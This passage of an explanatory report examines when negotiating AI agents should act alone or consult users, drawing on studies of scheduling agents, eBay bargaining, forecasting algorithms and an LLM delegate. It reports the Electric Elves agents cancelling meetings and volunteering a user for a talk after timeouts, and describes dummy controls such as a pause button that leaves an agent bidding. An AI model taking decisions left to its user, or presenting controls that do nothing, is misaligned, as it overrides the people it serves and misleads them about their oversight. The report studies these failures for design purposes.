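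All these thresholds assume that the agent's probabilities are accurate. Suppose it puts p at 0.95 when the true figure is 0.8. If the offer is certain to stay open, the agent accepts at once and earns $20 on average, while asking would have earned $27. A designer can check for this error by comparing the agent's estimates with users' answers. Users should want about nine in ten of the offers it rates at 0.9. An agent built on a language model needs the same check, because it can explain a poor guess fluently. But an agent that never asks when its estimate is above 0.92 collects no answers to check those estimates against, so it should sometimes ask anyway.

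The agent can also take a smaller step than accepting. When LookOut could not find an exact date in a message, it opened the calendar at the most likely week and left the rest to the user. The bicycle agent could ask the seller whether Saturday is possible. Under most protocols this does not commit the user to anything, and if the seller says yes, the agent no longer needs to ask about Thursday.

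### What to do when the user doesn't answer

*Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World* (Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe, 2011) describes an office where users, unlike those discussed so far, often did not reply to their agents. In 2000, the Electric Elves project at the University of Southern California's Information Sciences Institute gave each member of a research group an agent called Friday. A Friday could reschedule its user's meetings, put the user forward to give a talk and order lunch.

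The first version learned from its user's choices. It used one decision tree to choose an action and another to choose whether to ask first. When the second tree called for a question, Friday waited for the answer however long it took, while the user's colleagues sat in the meeting room. The team then added a time limit of five minutes, after which Friday decided by itself. It made some bad mistakes:

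- Tambe's Friday cancelled a meeting with the division director because it had generalised too far from its training examples.
- Pynadath's Friday cancelled the group's weekly research meeting when the time limit ran out.
- Another Friday postponed one meeting almost 50 times, by five minutes each time.
- Tambe's Friday volunteered Tambe for a presentation that Tambe did not want to give, again after a time limit had run out.

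Two of these errors came directly from the time limit. After five minutes without a reply, the agent took back a decision that its own rules had left to the user, although it was no better able to decide than before. The repeated postponements instead happened because Friday applied a learned rule correctly each time but never compared fifty small delays with one large one.

The team's solution was a transfer-of-control strategy, a plan made in advance that sets who decides, for how long, and how the agent gains time. In their notation, H(5)A means that the human has five minutes to decide before the agent takes over. D is an action that relaxes the deadline, such as postponing the meeting by 15 minutes. Under HDHA, the agent asks the human, relaxes the deadline, waits again, and decides itself if there is still no answer.

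To compare plans, the agent needs to estimate how good each party's decision would be, how soon the user is likely to answer, how much waiting costs, and what it would pay and gain by buying time. For a plan that gives the user until time T, the expected value is

∫₀ᵀ P(t) [Q_user − W(t)] dt + S(T) [Q_agent − W(T)]

Here P(t) is the probability density of an answer at time t, W(t) is the penalty for waiting until then, and S(T) is the probability that the user hasn't answered by T. Q_user and Q_agent are the expected values of the user's and the agent's decisions. The first part covers users who answer in time, and the second covers the rest.

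The agent can make the same comparison minute by minute for the bicycle. Suppose it is 80% sure about Thursday and has already sent its question, so the $5 is spent. Accepting now is worth $20, and having the user's answer first would raise that to $32, a gain of $12. Scerri and colleagues put the average response time at five minutes for a user at a workstation and an hour for one reached on a handheld device. With a five-minute average, the chance of an answer makes each minute of waiting worth about $12/5, or $2.40. If the seller has a 2% chance of leaving in any minute, waiting also puts 0.02 × $20, or $0.40, at risk, so the agent should wait. With an hour's average, a minute of waiting is worth only $0.20, which is less than the $0.40 at risk, so the agent should accept.

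This comparison does not change as time passes, so if waiting was right in the first minute, it is still right in the twentieth. Scerri and colleagues showed more generally that when the user's chance of answering stays constant and the harm from waiting does not accelerate, an agent that has handed over a decision should leave it with the user indefinitely rather than set a fixed time limit.

Most negotiations have a deadline, so the agent needs a fallback, based on its estimate, in case the user doesn't answer in time. If the bicycle offer lapses after half an hour and p is 0.8, the agent should accept just before the deadline. If p is 0.4, it should let the offer lapse, because accepting would lose $20 on average. The agent should ask first in both cases, but without an answer it should go by the original threshold of 0.6. When the fallback is to accept, asking gives the user time to veto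 the deal.

The agent can also ask the seller to hold the offer. Suppose this lowers the chance that the seller leaves from 0.2 to 0.05. When p is 0.7, the hold is worth 0.15 × 0.7 × $40, or $4.20, so the agent could pay a fee of up to about $4. Scerri and colleagues found, in one version of their model, that extra time helps most when the user's chance of answering is neither very high nor very low. Extra time makes little difference if the user is about to answer anyway or is asleep.

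### How the new plans worked in the office

The second version of Friday used a Markov decision process, a method that calculates the best action in advance for every situation the agent might meet. Each meeting had 2,800 possible situations, which varied by factors such as the time, the user's location and any earlier delays. A typical plan was to ask, wait, and then postpone the meeting by 15 minutes. Each further delay carried a larger penalty in the calculation, and the designers effectively ruled out a fourth.

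The model's scores show why waiting forever had failed. For a small meeting with the user in the office, acting alone scored 14.8, asking before acting scored 41.9, and asking and waiting without limit scored −277. For a large meeting with the user away from the department, acting alone and asking first both scored 14.6.

Users could add rules that the calculation had to respect. Some barred their agents from moving meetings to lunchtime. Others required their agents to ask them in certain situations, such as when they were in their office and a meeting was due. Like hard advice in PTIME, these rules don't require users to supply probabilities, and the agent can still choose the best plan the rules allow.

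Ten people used the system heavily between June and December 2000, and their agents monitored nearly 700 meetings. For most users, about half the meetings were delayed, and the agent usually made at least half of those delays on its own. The group also used auctions to choose speakers for its research meetings. Agents settled five of the seven auctions, and people settled the other two, which involved exceptional circumstances such as a first-time visitor.

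Scerri and colleagues report that the agents never repeated the four serious errors, and that the remaining mistakes were mostly questions asked a few minutes too early. This is encouraging, but it comes from a before-and-after comparison by the people who built the system and were among its users. Some users had also adapted to their agents by coming to meetings a minute or two early, in case Friday decided they were late and postponed the meeting.

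In a separate test, the researchers increased the penalty for rescheduling and counted the situations in which Friday would ask the user. The number rose and then fell. When the penalty was low, a mistake did little harm, so Friday acted alone. When it was very high, Friday could safely rule out rescheduling without asking. The user's input was most useful between these extremes. Requiring approval for every high-stakes action may therefore make an agent ask questions with obvious answers.

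Simple plans were sometimes enough. The conditions for choosing a speaker hardly varied from week to week, so three lines of code could replace the whole decision process. The code left the decision with the human team leader at first, then let the agent make it. In a replay of three auctions, both versions closed the bidding at similar times. A plan this simple may be enough for an agent that renews the same phone contract every year, but an agent that deals with many kinds of sellers probably needs a more elaborate one.

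### What waiting costs on eBay

The bicycle example assumes that waiting always carries the same risk. *The Effects of Delay in Bargaining* (Fong and Waisman, 2025) measures how delay affected millions of negotiations between people on eBay in 2012 and 2013. Sellers could invite offers below their listed price. Each side could make up to three offers, and each offer stood for 48 hours unless the item was sold to someone else. Sellers took 5.4 hours on average to make a counteroffer and buyers took 6.1, but half of all counteroffers came within about an hour and a half.

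People who answer late may differ from those who answer early. A seller might hesitate over a valuable item, and the item itself might also affect the buyer's reply. To separate the effect of delay from these other causes, Fong and Waisman used each person's delay in their previous negotiation, with someone else and over a different item. A person who is spending little time online that week will be slow in both negotiations. The method works only if nothing else links the two negotiations in a way that affects the other side's reply, and it excludes people bargaining on eBay for the first time.

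They estimated these effects of doubling the average delay before a counteroffer, in percentage points:

| What happens next | When the seller is slow | When the buyer is slow |
|---|---|---|
| The other side makes another offer | −1.7 | −2.1 |
| The other side accepts | −0.4 | +1.3 |
| The other side declines | +1.9 | +0.9 |
| The two reach a deal | −1.3 | No significant change |

Slow sellers lose some sales, while slow buyers get more acceptances and more refusals, which roughly cancel out. For goods listed at $29 or less, however, slowness lowered buyers' chance of a deal by roughly three percentage points, from about 60%.

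Fong and Waisman suggest that a slow reply signals that someone can do without the deal, because people with a lot to gain usually hurry. As Fong put it in Kellogg Insight's *In Price Negotiations, Every Second Counts* (2026), "if you see a person delaying, you assume they don't care as much". A buyer who draws this conclusion can often find another seller, while a seller who has waited a long time for an offer may prefer to take it. Long delays had less effect when the original offer had arrived between midnight and 5 a.m., when the other person was probably asleep. The data fit this explanation but don't rule out others, such as buyers losing interest.

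These results change the bicycle calculation in two ways. When the agent is considering a standing offer, the main danger is that another buyer takes the bicycle. On eBay, this happened to about 4% of sellers' first counteroffers before the buyer had responded. With this risk set at 0.04 instead of 0.2, the agent should ask between about 0.13 and 0.89, which is close to the range for an offer that is certain to stand. The 4% reflects how fast buyers replied, so a user who takes two days would run a greater risk. Outside eBay, a seller may also withdraw an offer at any time.

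The cost of pausing to consult the user about a counteroffer depends on which side the agent represents. For a seller with $40 to gain, a 1.3-percentage-point drop in the chance of a sale costs about 50 cents. Sellers who waited also sold for about $0.74 more, which recovers part of the loss. For a buyer, the average cost is close to zero, except on cheap goods. An extra five or six hours on eBay thus costs much less than the $5 of attention in the example, so an agent there should give avoiding interruptions to its user priority over replying quickly.

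These figures may not apply to software agents. Nearly everyone on eBay took a while to reply, so a slow answer was unremarkable. An hour's silence would stand out much more from an agent that had answered every earlier message within seconds.

### Choosing the question

An agent often has several questions it could ask. Baarslag and colleagues propose weighing the bother to the user against the expected value of information, which is how much the agent expects the answer to improve its result. The agent starts with a range of possible values for each deal. It might ask the user to rate a deal or compare two, and it updates its estimates after each answer. Baarslag and colleagues noted in 2017 that most of this problem was still unsolved, though it was first raised in 2001.

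In the earlier example of the $460 offer, there is a 70% chance that Thursday suits the user, and the seller will wait. Without more information, the agent accepts and gains $10 on average. If it asks about Thursday first, it gains $40 in 70% of cases and nothing in the rest, or $28 on average. Asking therefore adds $18 on average, or $13 after subtracting the $5 cost of asking.

Now suppose the offer includes the lock, and the agent isn't sure whether the lock is worth $5 more or $5 less to the user than it assumed. Accepting is then worth either $15 or $5 on average. The agent accepts in both cases, so the answer is worth nothing. An agent that asks about whatever it knows least about will ask useless questions like this one. It should ask only when an answer could change its next move.

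The same calculation works for a more general question, such as whether weekday collections usually suit the user. Suppose a yes has a 60% chance and would raise the probability that Thursday suits the user to 0.9, while a no would lower it to 0.4. The agent would accept after a yes, gaining $30 on average, and decline after a no. Its average gain across both answers would be $18, which is $8 more than without asking. For this one offer, the direct question about Thursday is worth more than twice as much as the general one.

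If three similar offers are likely, a general answer is worth about $24 and requires one interruption, while three direct answers are worth $54 and require three. At $5 per interruption, the direct questions have a higher net value, $39 against $19. The general question becomes the better choice once an interruption costs more than $15, which could happen if the user is busy or tired of repeated requests.

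The value of a question also depends on when the agent asks it. If the chance that a seller will insist on Thursday is one in four, asking before the negotiation is worth a quarter of $18, or $4.50, which is less than the question costs. It is better to ask once a seller insists, provided the seller can wait for the answer. This is the argument for what Baarslag and colleagues call preference elicitation on the fly, in which the agent asks during the negotiation instead of giving the user a long questionnaire beforehand.

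### Taking over from the user and giving way

Sometimes the user is bargaining and the agent has to decide whether to step in. Roboticists have studied a similar problem in human-robot teams. *Mixed-Initiative Human-Robot Interaction* (Jiang and Arkin, 2015) classifies and surveys such systems. *Toward Initiative Decision-Making for Distributed Human-Robot Teams* (Jiang and Odom, 2018) tests a rule for when a robot should take control from its operator.

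In their simulation, an operator steered a robot around a disaster area in search of ten victims. At each step, the robot estimated whether the operator was searching the immediate surroundings or moving on. It also tracked how much of the nearby area its camera had covered and whether it had found a victim. It used this information to decide whether to follow the operator's command or take control. For example, if the operator stayed too long in an area the camera had already covered, the robot could move somewhere new.

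Jiang and Odom simulated three kinds of operator. The novice moved at random, the expert knew where the victims were, and the intermediate operator behaved like each of them half the time. Over 30 runs, the rule significantly improved the search for the novice and the intermediate operator. It made no significant difference for the expert, because the robot rarely intervened. These results show that the rule could distinguish good steering from bad without information about the operator's skill. No real operators took part, so the study doesn't show how people would react. Jiang and Odom warn that a robot could damage trust by taking control from a person.

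The rule is harder to apply to bargaining. The robot and its operator had the same goal of finding victims, and the robot could measure how much of the area they had searched. An agent helping a user buy a bicycle can detect that the user has bid $430 five times and that two rounds remain, but not whether the user is stuck or has decided that the bicycle isn't worth more. Unless otherwise specified in the mandate, the agent should suggest a higher bid and let the user choose.

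Researchers on automation disagree about who should have the final say. Jiang and Odom cite one school that always reserves it for the human operator, and Moray and colleagues, who give it to the machine when time is critical. A user can decide this in advance for cases such as an expiring offer. The mandate could let the agent accept any price up to $450 in the last minute if the user hasn't replied, even while the user is bargaining by hand.

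The agent should stop sending bids as soon as the user starts to write one, because two different bids from the same side would confuse the seller and might both be binding. It should also hand control to the user when the seller raises something that the mandate doesn't cover and the agent has no basis for estimating, such as a request to swap the bicycle for a guitar.

A user who takes over from the agent may forget to hand control back. Jiang and Odom mention earlier research in which robot operators rarely changed the level of autonomy, even when a change would have improved their performance. After the user has bargained by hand for a few rounds, the agent could offer to resume and show the bid it would send next.

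## Does visible control make people trust a negotiating agent?

Even if an agent acts and asks at the right moments, people may not use it because they don't trust it. The usual argument for visible controls is that users who see they can step in feel in control, and therefore trust the agent enough to use it.

Each step of this argument can fail. A user may never notice the veto button, or may notice it and still feel that the agent is in charge. A user may also feel in control but distrust the agent, for example because they keep having to correct its bids. And people sometimes use software they don't trust because doing the work by hand would be worse.

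### The feeling of control

In *How Might People Interact with Agents* (1994), an early source of the argument, the cognitive scientist Donald Norman expected the main difficulties with agents to be social rather than technical. People would need to feel in control of software that answered their mail and arranged their appointments. Their comfort would depend partly on understanding what the software did and partly on confidence in it. That confidence would take time to develop, just as drivers had needed decades to accept the automatic choke and the automatic transmission.

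Norman gave designers the technical task of building a system that really is under control and the social task of reassuring users that everything is going to plan. Users should be able to find out what the agent has done, rely on it not to do anything expensive without explicit permission, and trace and undo actions they object to. For the bicycle buyer, this would mean a log of bids, a rule that the agent must ask before bidding above $450, and a way to cancel. Norman expected people to want full reports at first and to find them annoying later. They would still want the reports to be available, just as people like being able to check their bank records even though they seldom find an error.

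The psychologist Ellen Skinner distinguished three meanings of control in a 1996 review, and Yu uses them as a framework. Actual control is how much control the person and the situation allow. Subjective control is how much control a person believes is available. Experienced control is the feeling of control a person has while trying to bring about a result. The bicycle buyer has actual control if the veto works, subjective control if they believe before the first bid that they could stop a bad deal, and experienced control if they feel they are influencing the price.

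Having control and feeling in control don't always go together. Yu cites research in which people who had long been unable to affect their situation still felt helpless after moving to one they could control. The opposite error is the illusion of control, in which people feel in control of events they cannot influence. A user whose agent happens to meet a desperate seller may credit the low price to their own choice of concession curve.

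### Buying travel insurance with and without a veto

Yu tested the argument in an online experiment with undergraduates at a North American university. Each student used an agent to buy travel insurance for a holiday in Alaska. They rated the issues and the options for each one, set limits on what the agent could accept, and chose a straight, Boulware or Conceder plan for its concessions, which they could adjust with sliders. The agent then bargained with several insurance sellers for fifteen minutes, while the student watched the offers or closed the browser. The sellers were also programs, with fixed preferences and plans.

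The experiment had a two-by-two design. It varied whether students could veto the agreement their agent reached, and whether the agent commented on the advantages and drawbacks of the limits and plan they were choosing. Students who did not get these comments received only basic explanations. Before the bargaining began, students answered questions about how restrictive they found the agent. Afterwards they answered questions about experienced control, trust, satisfaction, usefulness, effort and whether they intended to use such an agent again. Of the 386 students who registered, 152 provided complete data.

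Students who felt more in control also trusted their agents more. In Yu's statistical model, experienced control had a path coefficient of 0.387 for trust, 0.627 for satisfaction with the outcome and 0.253 for perceived usefulness. The trust coefficient means that a student one standard deviation higher in experienced control was about 0.39 standard deviations higher in trust, with the other influences in the model held constant.

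Trust was also the strongest predictor of students' intention to use an agent again, with a coefficient of 0.390, compared with 0.287 for satisfaction (including its indirect effects) and 0.165 for usefulness. Control had a modest effect on intention through trust, about 0.15, which is the product of the coefficients along that path (0.387 × 0.390). Yu measured only students' intentions, not whether they later used an agent.

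The veto itself had no significant effect on how restricted or how much in control the students felt, and only seven people used it. Yu's tables are inconsistent about which groups had the veto, so it is unclear what share of those who had it used it. Yu suggests that students with a good agreement didn't need a veto, and that some of the others preferred a mediocre agreement to none.

There are other possible reasons. The students rated the agent's restrictiveness before the bargaining, while the veto came into play only at the end. All of them had already set the agent's preferences, limits and plan, so the veto added little to the control they had. The sample was also small. With 152 people split about evenly between two groups, the experiment had a good chance of detecting a difference only if it was nearly half a standard deviation or more.

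Students who received comments from the agent found it more restrictive. Those who found it more restrictive reported more effort, and those who reported more effort felt less in control. Yu had intended the comments to help students make informed choices. But being told that every choice has a drawback can make choosing harder, and a user may take it as pressure to choose something else.

### Why feeling in control may not have caused the trust

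Yu's results support the claim that feeling in control is correlated with trusting an agent. They are weaker evidence that one causes the other, because the students reported both in the same survey, after they knew the outcome of the negotiation. Buying good insurance might itself have made a student feel in control, trust the agent and be satisfied.

Students with better outcomes felt more in control. They also reported less effort, although they had done most of the work before the bargaining started. Yu takes this as a possible sign that their assessments were biased. The statistical model adjusts for each agreement's score, but not for other reasons a student might have been pleased.

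The wording of the questions may also partly explain the high coefficient of 0.627. One of the seven statements that measured experienced control was "I felt that I made the agent make good decisions for me", and people who agree with that are probably satisfied with the outcome too.

Yu removed several statements from the trust scale because they fitted the statistical model poorly, including all three about whether the agent was capable, qualified and skilled. The remaining five covered whether the agent was trustworthy and had integrity, and whether the student felt secure, comfortable and content about relying on it. Students could therefore score high on trust without judging whether the agent was good at bargaining.

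A stronger experiment would randomly vary how much people can influence the agent. Before they learn the result, it would measure how much control they feel they have and how much they trust the agent. It would then observe whether they use the agent for another purchase.

### Changing a forecast by two points

Experiments on forecasting provide better evidence about cause because researchers randomly assigned people some control or none, then recorded their choices. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey had earlier found that most people were willing to rely on an algorithm when they knew nothing about its performance. After seeing it make mistakes, people were much more likely to choose a human's forecasts, even if they had also seen the algorithm outperform the human. The researchers called this algorithm aversion.

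Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, tried to reduce people's reluctance to rely on algorithms. In their first experiment, 288 people in a laboratory estimated the percentile ranks of 20 high-school students on a mathematics test, and could earn up to $5 for accuracy. They could use either their own forecasts or those of a statistical model, which they knew was wrong by 17.5 percentiles on average. If they chose the model, some had to use its forecasts unchanged, some could adjust each one by up to 10 percentiles, and some could replace 10 of the 20 with their own.

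The second experiment, with 816 people online, varied the size of the permitted adjustment. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency* (Bohlen, Kruschel and colleagues, 2025) later repeated the basic comparison with 280 people and a new task, predicting hourly bicycle rentals.

| Task | What people could change | Share who chose the model |
|---|---|---|
| Test ranks, laboratory | Nothing | 32% |
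| | Half of the forecasts, by any amount | 73% |
| | Every forecast, by up to 10 percentiles | 76% |
| Test ranks, online | Nothing | 47% |
| | Every forecast, by up to 2 percentiles | 68% |
| | Every forecast, by up to 5 percentiles | 71% |
| | Every forecast, by up to 10 percentiles | 71% |
| Bicycle rentals, online | Nothing | 51% |
| | Every forecast, by up to 50 rentals | 74% |

In all three experiments, many more people chose the model when they could adjust its forecasts. Cutting the adjustment limit from 10 percentiles to 2 made no detectable difference to that choice, and people with the limit of 2 changed the forecasts by only 1.33 percentiles on average. Dietvorst and colleagues conclude that people wanted some control over the result, but not necessarily more control.

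This may also help explain why the veto in Yu's experiment had no measurable effect. All the students already had some control, so the veto only gave them more. The comparison is loose because Yu measured feelings about an agent, while the forecasting experiments measured whether people chose a model or their own judgment.

People who could adjust the model also made more accurate forecasts, mainly because more of them used it and it forecast better than they did. In Dietvorst and colleagues' third experiment, all 818 people had to use the model for a first round of forecasts. The researchers randomly decided who could adjust it and who had to take its forecasts unchanged. After learning how accurate they had been, people chose a method for a second round. Those who had been able to adjust the model were more satisfied with the process, more likely to think the model forecast better than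 they did, and more likely to use a model again.

Seeing how the model worked had less effect than being able to change it. Bohlen and colleagues showed half their participants charts of how factors such as temperature and time of day affected the predictions. Among those who then had to decide whether to use the model, 64% of people who had seen the charts chose it, compared with 60% of those who had not, which is not a significant difference. Participants saw the charts only once, and nobody checked whether they had studied them. Explanations may still help people decide on a particular bid. But to get people to use the agent, a designer should probably let the bicycle buyer alter the concession curve rather than show a chart of it.

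### How far these results apply to bargaining

The closest equivalent in the bicycle sale would be to let the user change each of the agent's bids by up to $2, which would barely affect the negotiation. But none of these experiments tested this in bargaining, where a person may care more about a few large decisions, such as whether to pay $495, than about small changes to every bid.

Not everyone needs persuading to trust an algorithm. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, point out that people already rely widely on algorithmic advice, from web searches to film recommendations, which is hard to reconcile with a general aversion to algorithms. In a further experiment, Dietvorst and colleagues found that people also preferred another participant's forecasts when they could modify them, so a user would probably want the same control over a human broker.

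The benefit also depends on how people use their control. Bohlen and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Sele and Chugunova that, according to its title, found that putting a human in the loop increased the uptake of automated decisions but reduced their accuracy. In the forecasting experiments, the gain from wider use of the model was larger than any loss from people's changes. A narrow limit on each change helps keep the loss smaller than the gain.

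People may override an algorithm to look skilled, not only because they distrust it. *Reputational Algorithm Aversion* (2024) presents a theoretical model of a worker whose employer is judging their skill. A worker who always repeats the algorithm's forecast shows no skill of their own, so less skilled workers override it too often to look skilled. They do this more when the algorithm is more uncertain. An employee who buys supplies through an agent could have the same motive, and a more reassuring display wouldn't remove it.

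The timing of control may also matter. *Algorithmic Transparency in Forecasting Support Systems* (2024) reports research in which people who could choose a forecasting model and its settings were more satisfied and made fewer changes to its forecasts afterwards. If negotiation works the same way, users who choose their agent's concession plan may override fewer of its bids.

### Bargaining over the data on one's phone

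In most of these studies, people had little to lose. *Automated privacy negotiations with preference uncertainty* (Filipczuk, Baarslag and colleagues, 2022) made the stakes more personal, though still in a laboratory. The researchers asked 132 students at the University of Southampton to install an app on their own phones and trade access to their contacts, text messages, photos, browsing history and list of installed apps. Sharing more data earned more points, which were converted to a payment of between £5 and £10. The students believed that everything they shared would appear on a public website, but the researchers published none of it and told them so afterwards.

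The study had four groups of 33 students. The first received fixed offers for a bundle of data and could only accept or decline. The second could change any item in the offer to "share" or "don't share" and give up 10 points to ask for a new price. The third and fourth could do the same, but they started from settings an agent had already negotiated for them. One agent learned each student's preferences from their earlier choices. The other sorted students into three types by how much they tended to share. After each of eight rounds, students saw samples of the data they had shared and marked whether they were happy about sharing it or regretted it.

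Students who could negotiate shared their data about 2.5 times as often as those with fixed offers. Students regretted about 16% of the permissions they gave, with no significant difference between the groups. If both groups regretted 16%, the students who could negotiate would have regretted more permissions in total, about 40 out of 250 for every 16 out of 100 among students with fixed offers.

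The study is weak evidence about trust in agents, because the students didn't know an agent was involved. Negotiating by hand also greatly increased sharing. Students who negotiated by hand shared their list of apps 3.5 times as often as students who had fixed offers, and students whose agent sorted users by type shared it nearly four times as often. For text messages, the two groups shared almost twice and nearly three times as often. Much of the increase therefore came from being able to refuse one item without refusing the whole bundle. Filipczuk and colleagues add that the points may have made sharing feel like a game.

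The agents' suggestions were only slightly better than chance, if at all. Students who negotiated by hand kept about 61% of the random settings they started with. Those using the agents kept 65% of the settings from the one that sorted students by type and 59% from the one that learned individual preferences, although the second agent improved over the eight rounds. Random settings should match a person's wishes only about half the time, so some students were probably accepting whatever settings appeared on the screen, even though they could change every item.

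### When confidence is deserved

Visible control can increase people's confidence in an agent without making the agent any better. In Dietvorst and colleagues' third experiment, everyone worked with the same model, but those who had been able to adjust it thought more highly of it compared with their own judgment. Their higher opinion was justified in this case, because the model's forecasts were usually better than theirs.

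The same increase in confidence could harm users if the agent were bad at negotiating. Suppose users who bargain for themselves pay $465 for a bicycle on average, while a good agent pays $450 and a bad one pays $480. Suppose also that a small, nearly powerless control raises the share of users who delegate from 47% to 70%, as in the second forecasting experiment. The average price across all users then falls by 0.23 × $15, or $3.45, if the agent is good, and rises by the same amount if it is bad.

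To test whether visible controls do more than reassure people, a designer can give a good agent and a poor one the same controls. If people trust both equally, the controls aren't helping them tell the agents apart. A record of what each agent paid, next to the prices of similar bicycles, would help more. Norman thought people's lack of confidence in automation was justified, given how often large and complex systems had failed. Reassuring people without helping them judge the agent would remove a useful warning.

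Some controls could reassure people without changing what the agent does. A slider marked "bargain harder" might have no connection to the concession curve, or a pause button might freeze the display while the agent kept bidding. In Skinner's terms, such dummy controls give users no actual control, but they could make users believe they have it, and a good price might then convince them they had used it well. The two-percentile adjustment, by contrast, gave people a small amount of actual control, and they knew its limits when they chose the model.

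How often people use a control does not show whether it affects the negotiation. Only seven of Yu's students used the veto, but each of them cancelled an agreement with it. A better test is to run the same negotiation twice against a simulated seller, with and without the user's intervention, and compare the bids. If pressing pause never changes the bids, the pause button does not work.

A dummy control can be worse than no control, because people rely on it. Someone buying a bicycle might set the ceiling at $500, expecting to pause the agent at $470 and think it over. They press the pause button, which does nothing, and find in the morning that the agent has bought the bicycle for $495. If they had known they couldn't pause the agent, they would probably have set a lower ceiling.

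## What goes wrong when users have too much influence?

Controls that work can still cost users money. Users who can change every bid may replace a good one with a worse one. If they have to approve every bid, they may stop reading them. Users can also tell an agent to deceive the seller.

### An adviser, a coach and a delegate

In *Choose Your Agent*, Zhu, Thain and colleagues (2026) tested whether people bargain better when they keep control or give it up. They recruited 324 people online to trade coloured chips in groups of three, and analysed the 81 groups (243 people) in which everyone finished. Each player started with ten chips of every colour. A green chip was worth $0.50 to everyone, but the values of the other colours varied by player, and players knew only their own. On each turn, one player proposed a swap, such as seven red chips for three green ones, and the other two privately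 accepted or declined. If both accepted, the program picked one at random. A game had nine turns, three for each player, and players earned a bonus based on the value they gained by trading.

A swap benefits both sides when they value the colours differently, so better offers can increase the total gain, whereas the price in the bicycle sale only divides a fixed $100. For each game, the researchers calculated the largest gain the group could have made and scored the group by the share it achieved.

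Every group played three games in random order, each with a different assistant. The same model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, ran all three:

- The adviser recommended an offer or a reply, which the player could send, change or ignore.
- The coach commented on a move the player had drafted, and the player then made the final choice.
- The delegate chose a move and made it. The player could read its reasons but could not change or veto the move.

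Players could also act without the assistant on any turn. In simulations, all-agent groups achieved 59.5% of the possible gain, compared with 53.7% for groups of people in an earlier study.

After the games, 44% of players said they would choose the adviser if they played again, 19% the delegate, 15% the coach and 21% no assistant. One player who liked the adviser wrote, "I also like that I still have full control".

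Only access to the delegate seemed to raise the groups' scores. Groups with the delegate achieved about 62% of the possible gain, compared with 54% for all-human groups, an increase of 0.084. The p-value was 0.033, but it rose to 0.10, above the usual limit of 0.05, when Zhu and colleagues corrected for testing three assistants. The estimates for the adviser (0.006) and the coach (0.026) were close to zero. The all-human groups had played earlier, in a separate study, so the groups may have differed in ways other than the assistants. Groups with the delegate also scored higher than all-agent groups did in simulation, although players let the delegate make only about half of their proposals, so the true effect may be smaller than the estimate.

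Zhu and colleagues also report gains for individual players, but these are not separate evidence because the individual estimate of 0.028 is the group estimate divided by three. They then divide it by 64.6%, the share of players who let the delegate propose at least once, and get 0.043 as the gain from delegating. In doing so, they credit the whole gain to the players who delegated, but about half of it went to the third of players who made all their own proposals. Those players scored 0.218 on average, compared with 0.201 for players who let the delegate propose and 0.179 in the all-human groups.

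### The human filter

All three assistants ran on the same model, so Zhu and colleagues looked for an explanation in how players used its suggestions. Their explanation, which they call the "human filter," is that people ignored good proposals or made them more cautious before anyone else saw them.

Players asked the adviser for help with 55% of their proposals. They sent 70.6% of its recommendations unchanged and edited the other 29.4%. Of the edits, 49.1% made the trade smaller and 37.1% made it larger, and the average edit reduced the trade by 0.58 chips. The coach had even less influence. Only 30.5% of players changed their offer after its comments, and in 96% of replies to someone else's offer, players kept their original decision to accept or reject.

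The bicycle sale shows how such an edit can lose money. Suppose the lock is worth $14 to the user and $5 to the seller. Including it in the deal creates $9 of extra value, which the two can share by adjusting the price. A user who removes the lock from the agent's offer to keep things simple eliminates that $9.

The human filter is plausible, but the experiment gives only limited support for it. Players made just 14% of the adviser's recommended trades smaller (0.294 × 0.491). The other 86% went out at the same size or larger. The accepted trades also point away from the edits as the main cause. This table shows the average joint gain from each accepted trade, with the number of trades in brackets:

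| Assistant available | Proposals made with the assistant | Proposals made by hand |
|---|---|---|
| Adviser | $3.20 (158) | $2.68 (157) |
| Coach | $2.90 (157) | $2.75 (200) |
| Delegate | $3.29 (160) | $3.11 (186) |

Accepted trades that began with the adviser were almost as good and almost as numerous as the delegate's. Multiplying the averages by the number of trades shows that the delegate games produced about $179 more than the adviser games. Of that difference, $158 (88%) came from proposals people made by hand, in which the adviser's suggestions had no direct part.

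The table also leaves out failed proposals, each of which used up one of the nine turns. Players made 729 proposals in the adviser games, about 400 of them with the adviser's help. Other players accepted roughly 40% of the assisted proposals and 48% of those made by hand. Counting the failures, a proposal was worth about $1.26 with the adviser and $1.28 without. In the delegate games, it was worth $1.49 with the delegate and $1.54 by hand. The model's proposals created more value when they succeeded but succeeded less often, so players who preferred their own were not clearly making a mistake. The comparison is rough, because players may have asked for help on the harder turns.

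Zhu and colleagues suggest that the delegate improved proposals made by hand by showing everyone better offers. But the adviser games had nearly as many good AI-assisted trades and no such improvement. The researchers acknowledge that different people may have been bargaining by hand. A skilled player who wanted to stay in control could use the adviser, but in the delegate games would have to make proposals without AI help. This could explain why proposals made by hand looked better in the delegate games, but it would not explain a higher total for the group, which must come from a real effect of the delegate or from chance.

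The assistants also left players different amounts of time to think. Players had 60 seconds for each proposal, and the model took 10.55 seconds on average to respond. Players using the adviser or the coach had to read its answer and decide in the time that remained, while the delegate made the move for them. Zhu and colleagues accept that the wait for the model may have pushed people towards quick decisions of their own.

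The researchers also deliberately did not tell players that the model outperformed people in simulations. Players who edited its proposals may have been showing algorithm aversion, or just reasonable caution about a model whose record they didn't know. Researchers could test these explanations by telling some players the model's record and stopping the clock while the model runs. They could also compare each edited offer with the original recommendation by simulating the rest of the game from both.

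Zhu and colleagues propose giving players a limited time to veto the delegate's trades, but they did not test this. The delegate would work much as it did in the experiment if players rarely objected, but if they felt they had to check every trade, it would become an adviser whose recommendations take effect unless the player objects in time.

### What an edit may protect

Zhu and colleagues also give a reason not to treat every edit as an error. People often propose even swaps, such as one chip for one chip, when an uneven swap would create more value. Outside a game, an even offer can show that someone is trustworthy and wants to deal fairly. The score counted only the chips' value after nine turns, so it did not measure this benefit.

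Suppose the bicycle's seller is a colleague. The agent has brought the price down to $420, but the user raises the bid to $440 because the two will be working together for years. The extra $20 is a loss by the agent's measure, but it may have paid for goodwill that the mandate left out. An override can be the only way to express a preference that the user forgot to mention or didn't recognize until they saw the offer.

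Accountability is another reason to edit an agent's offer. An employee who buys supplies through an agent has to explain a bad contract to an employer, and "the agent agreed to it" is a poor reason. Checking and editing the offer takes time and may lower the expected gain, but the employee will at least know why the company signed.

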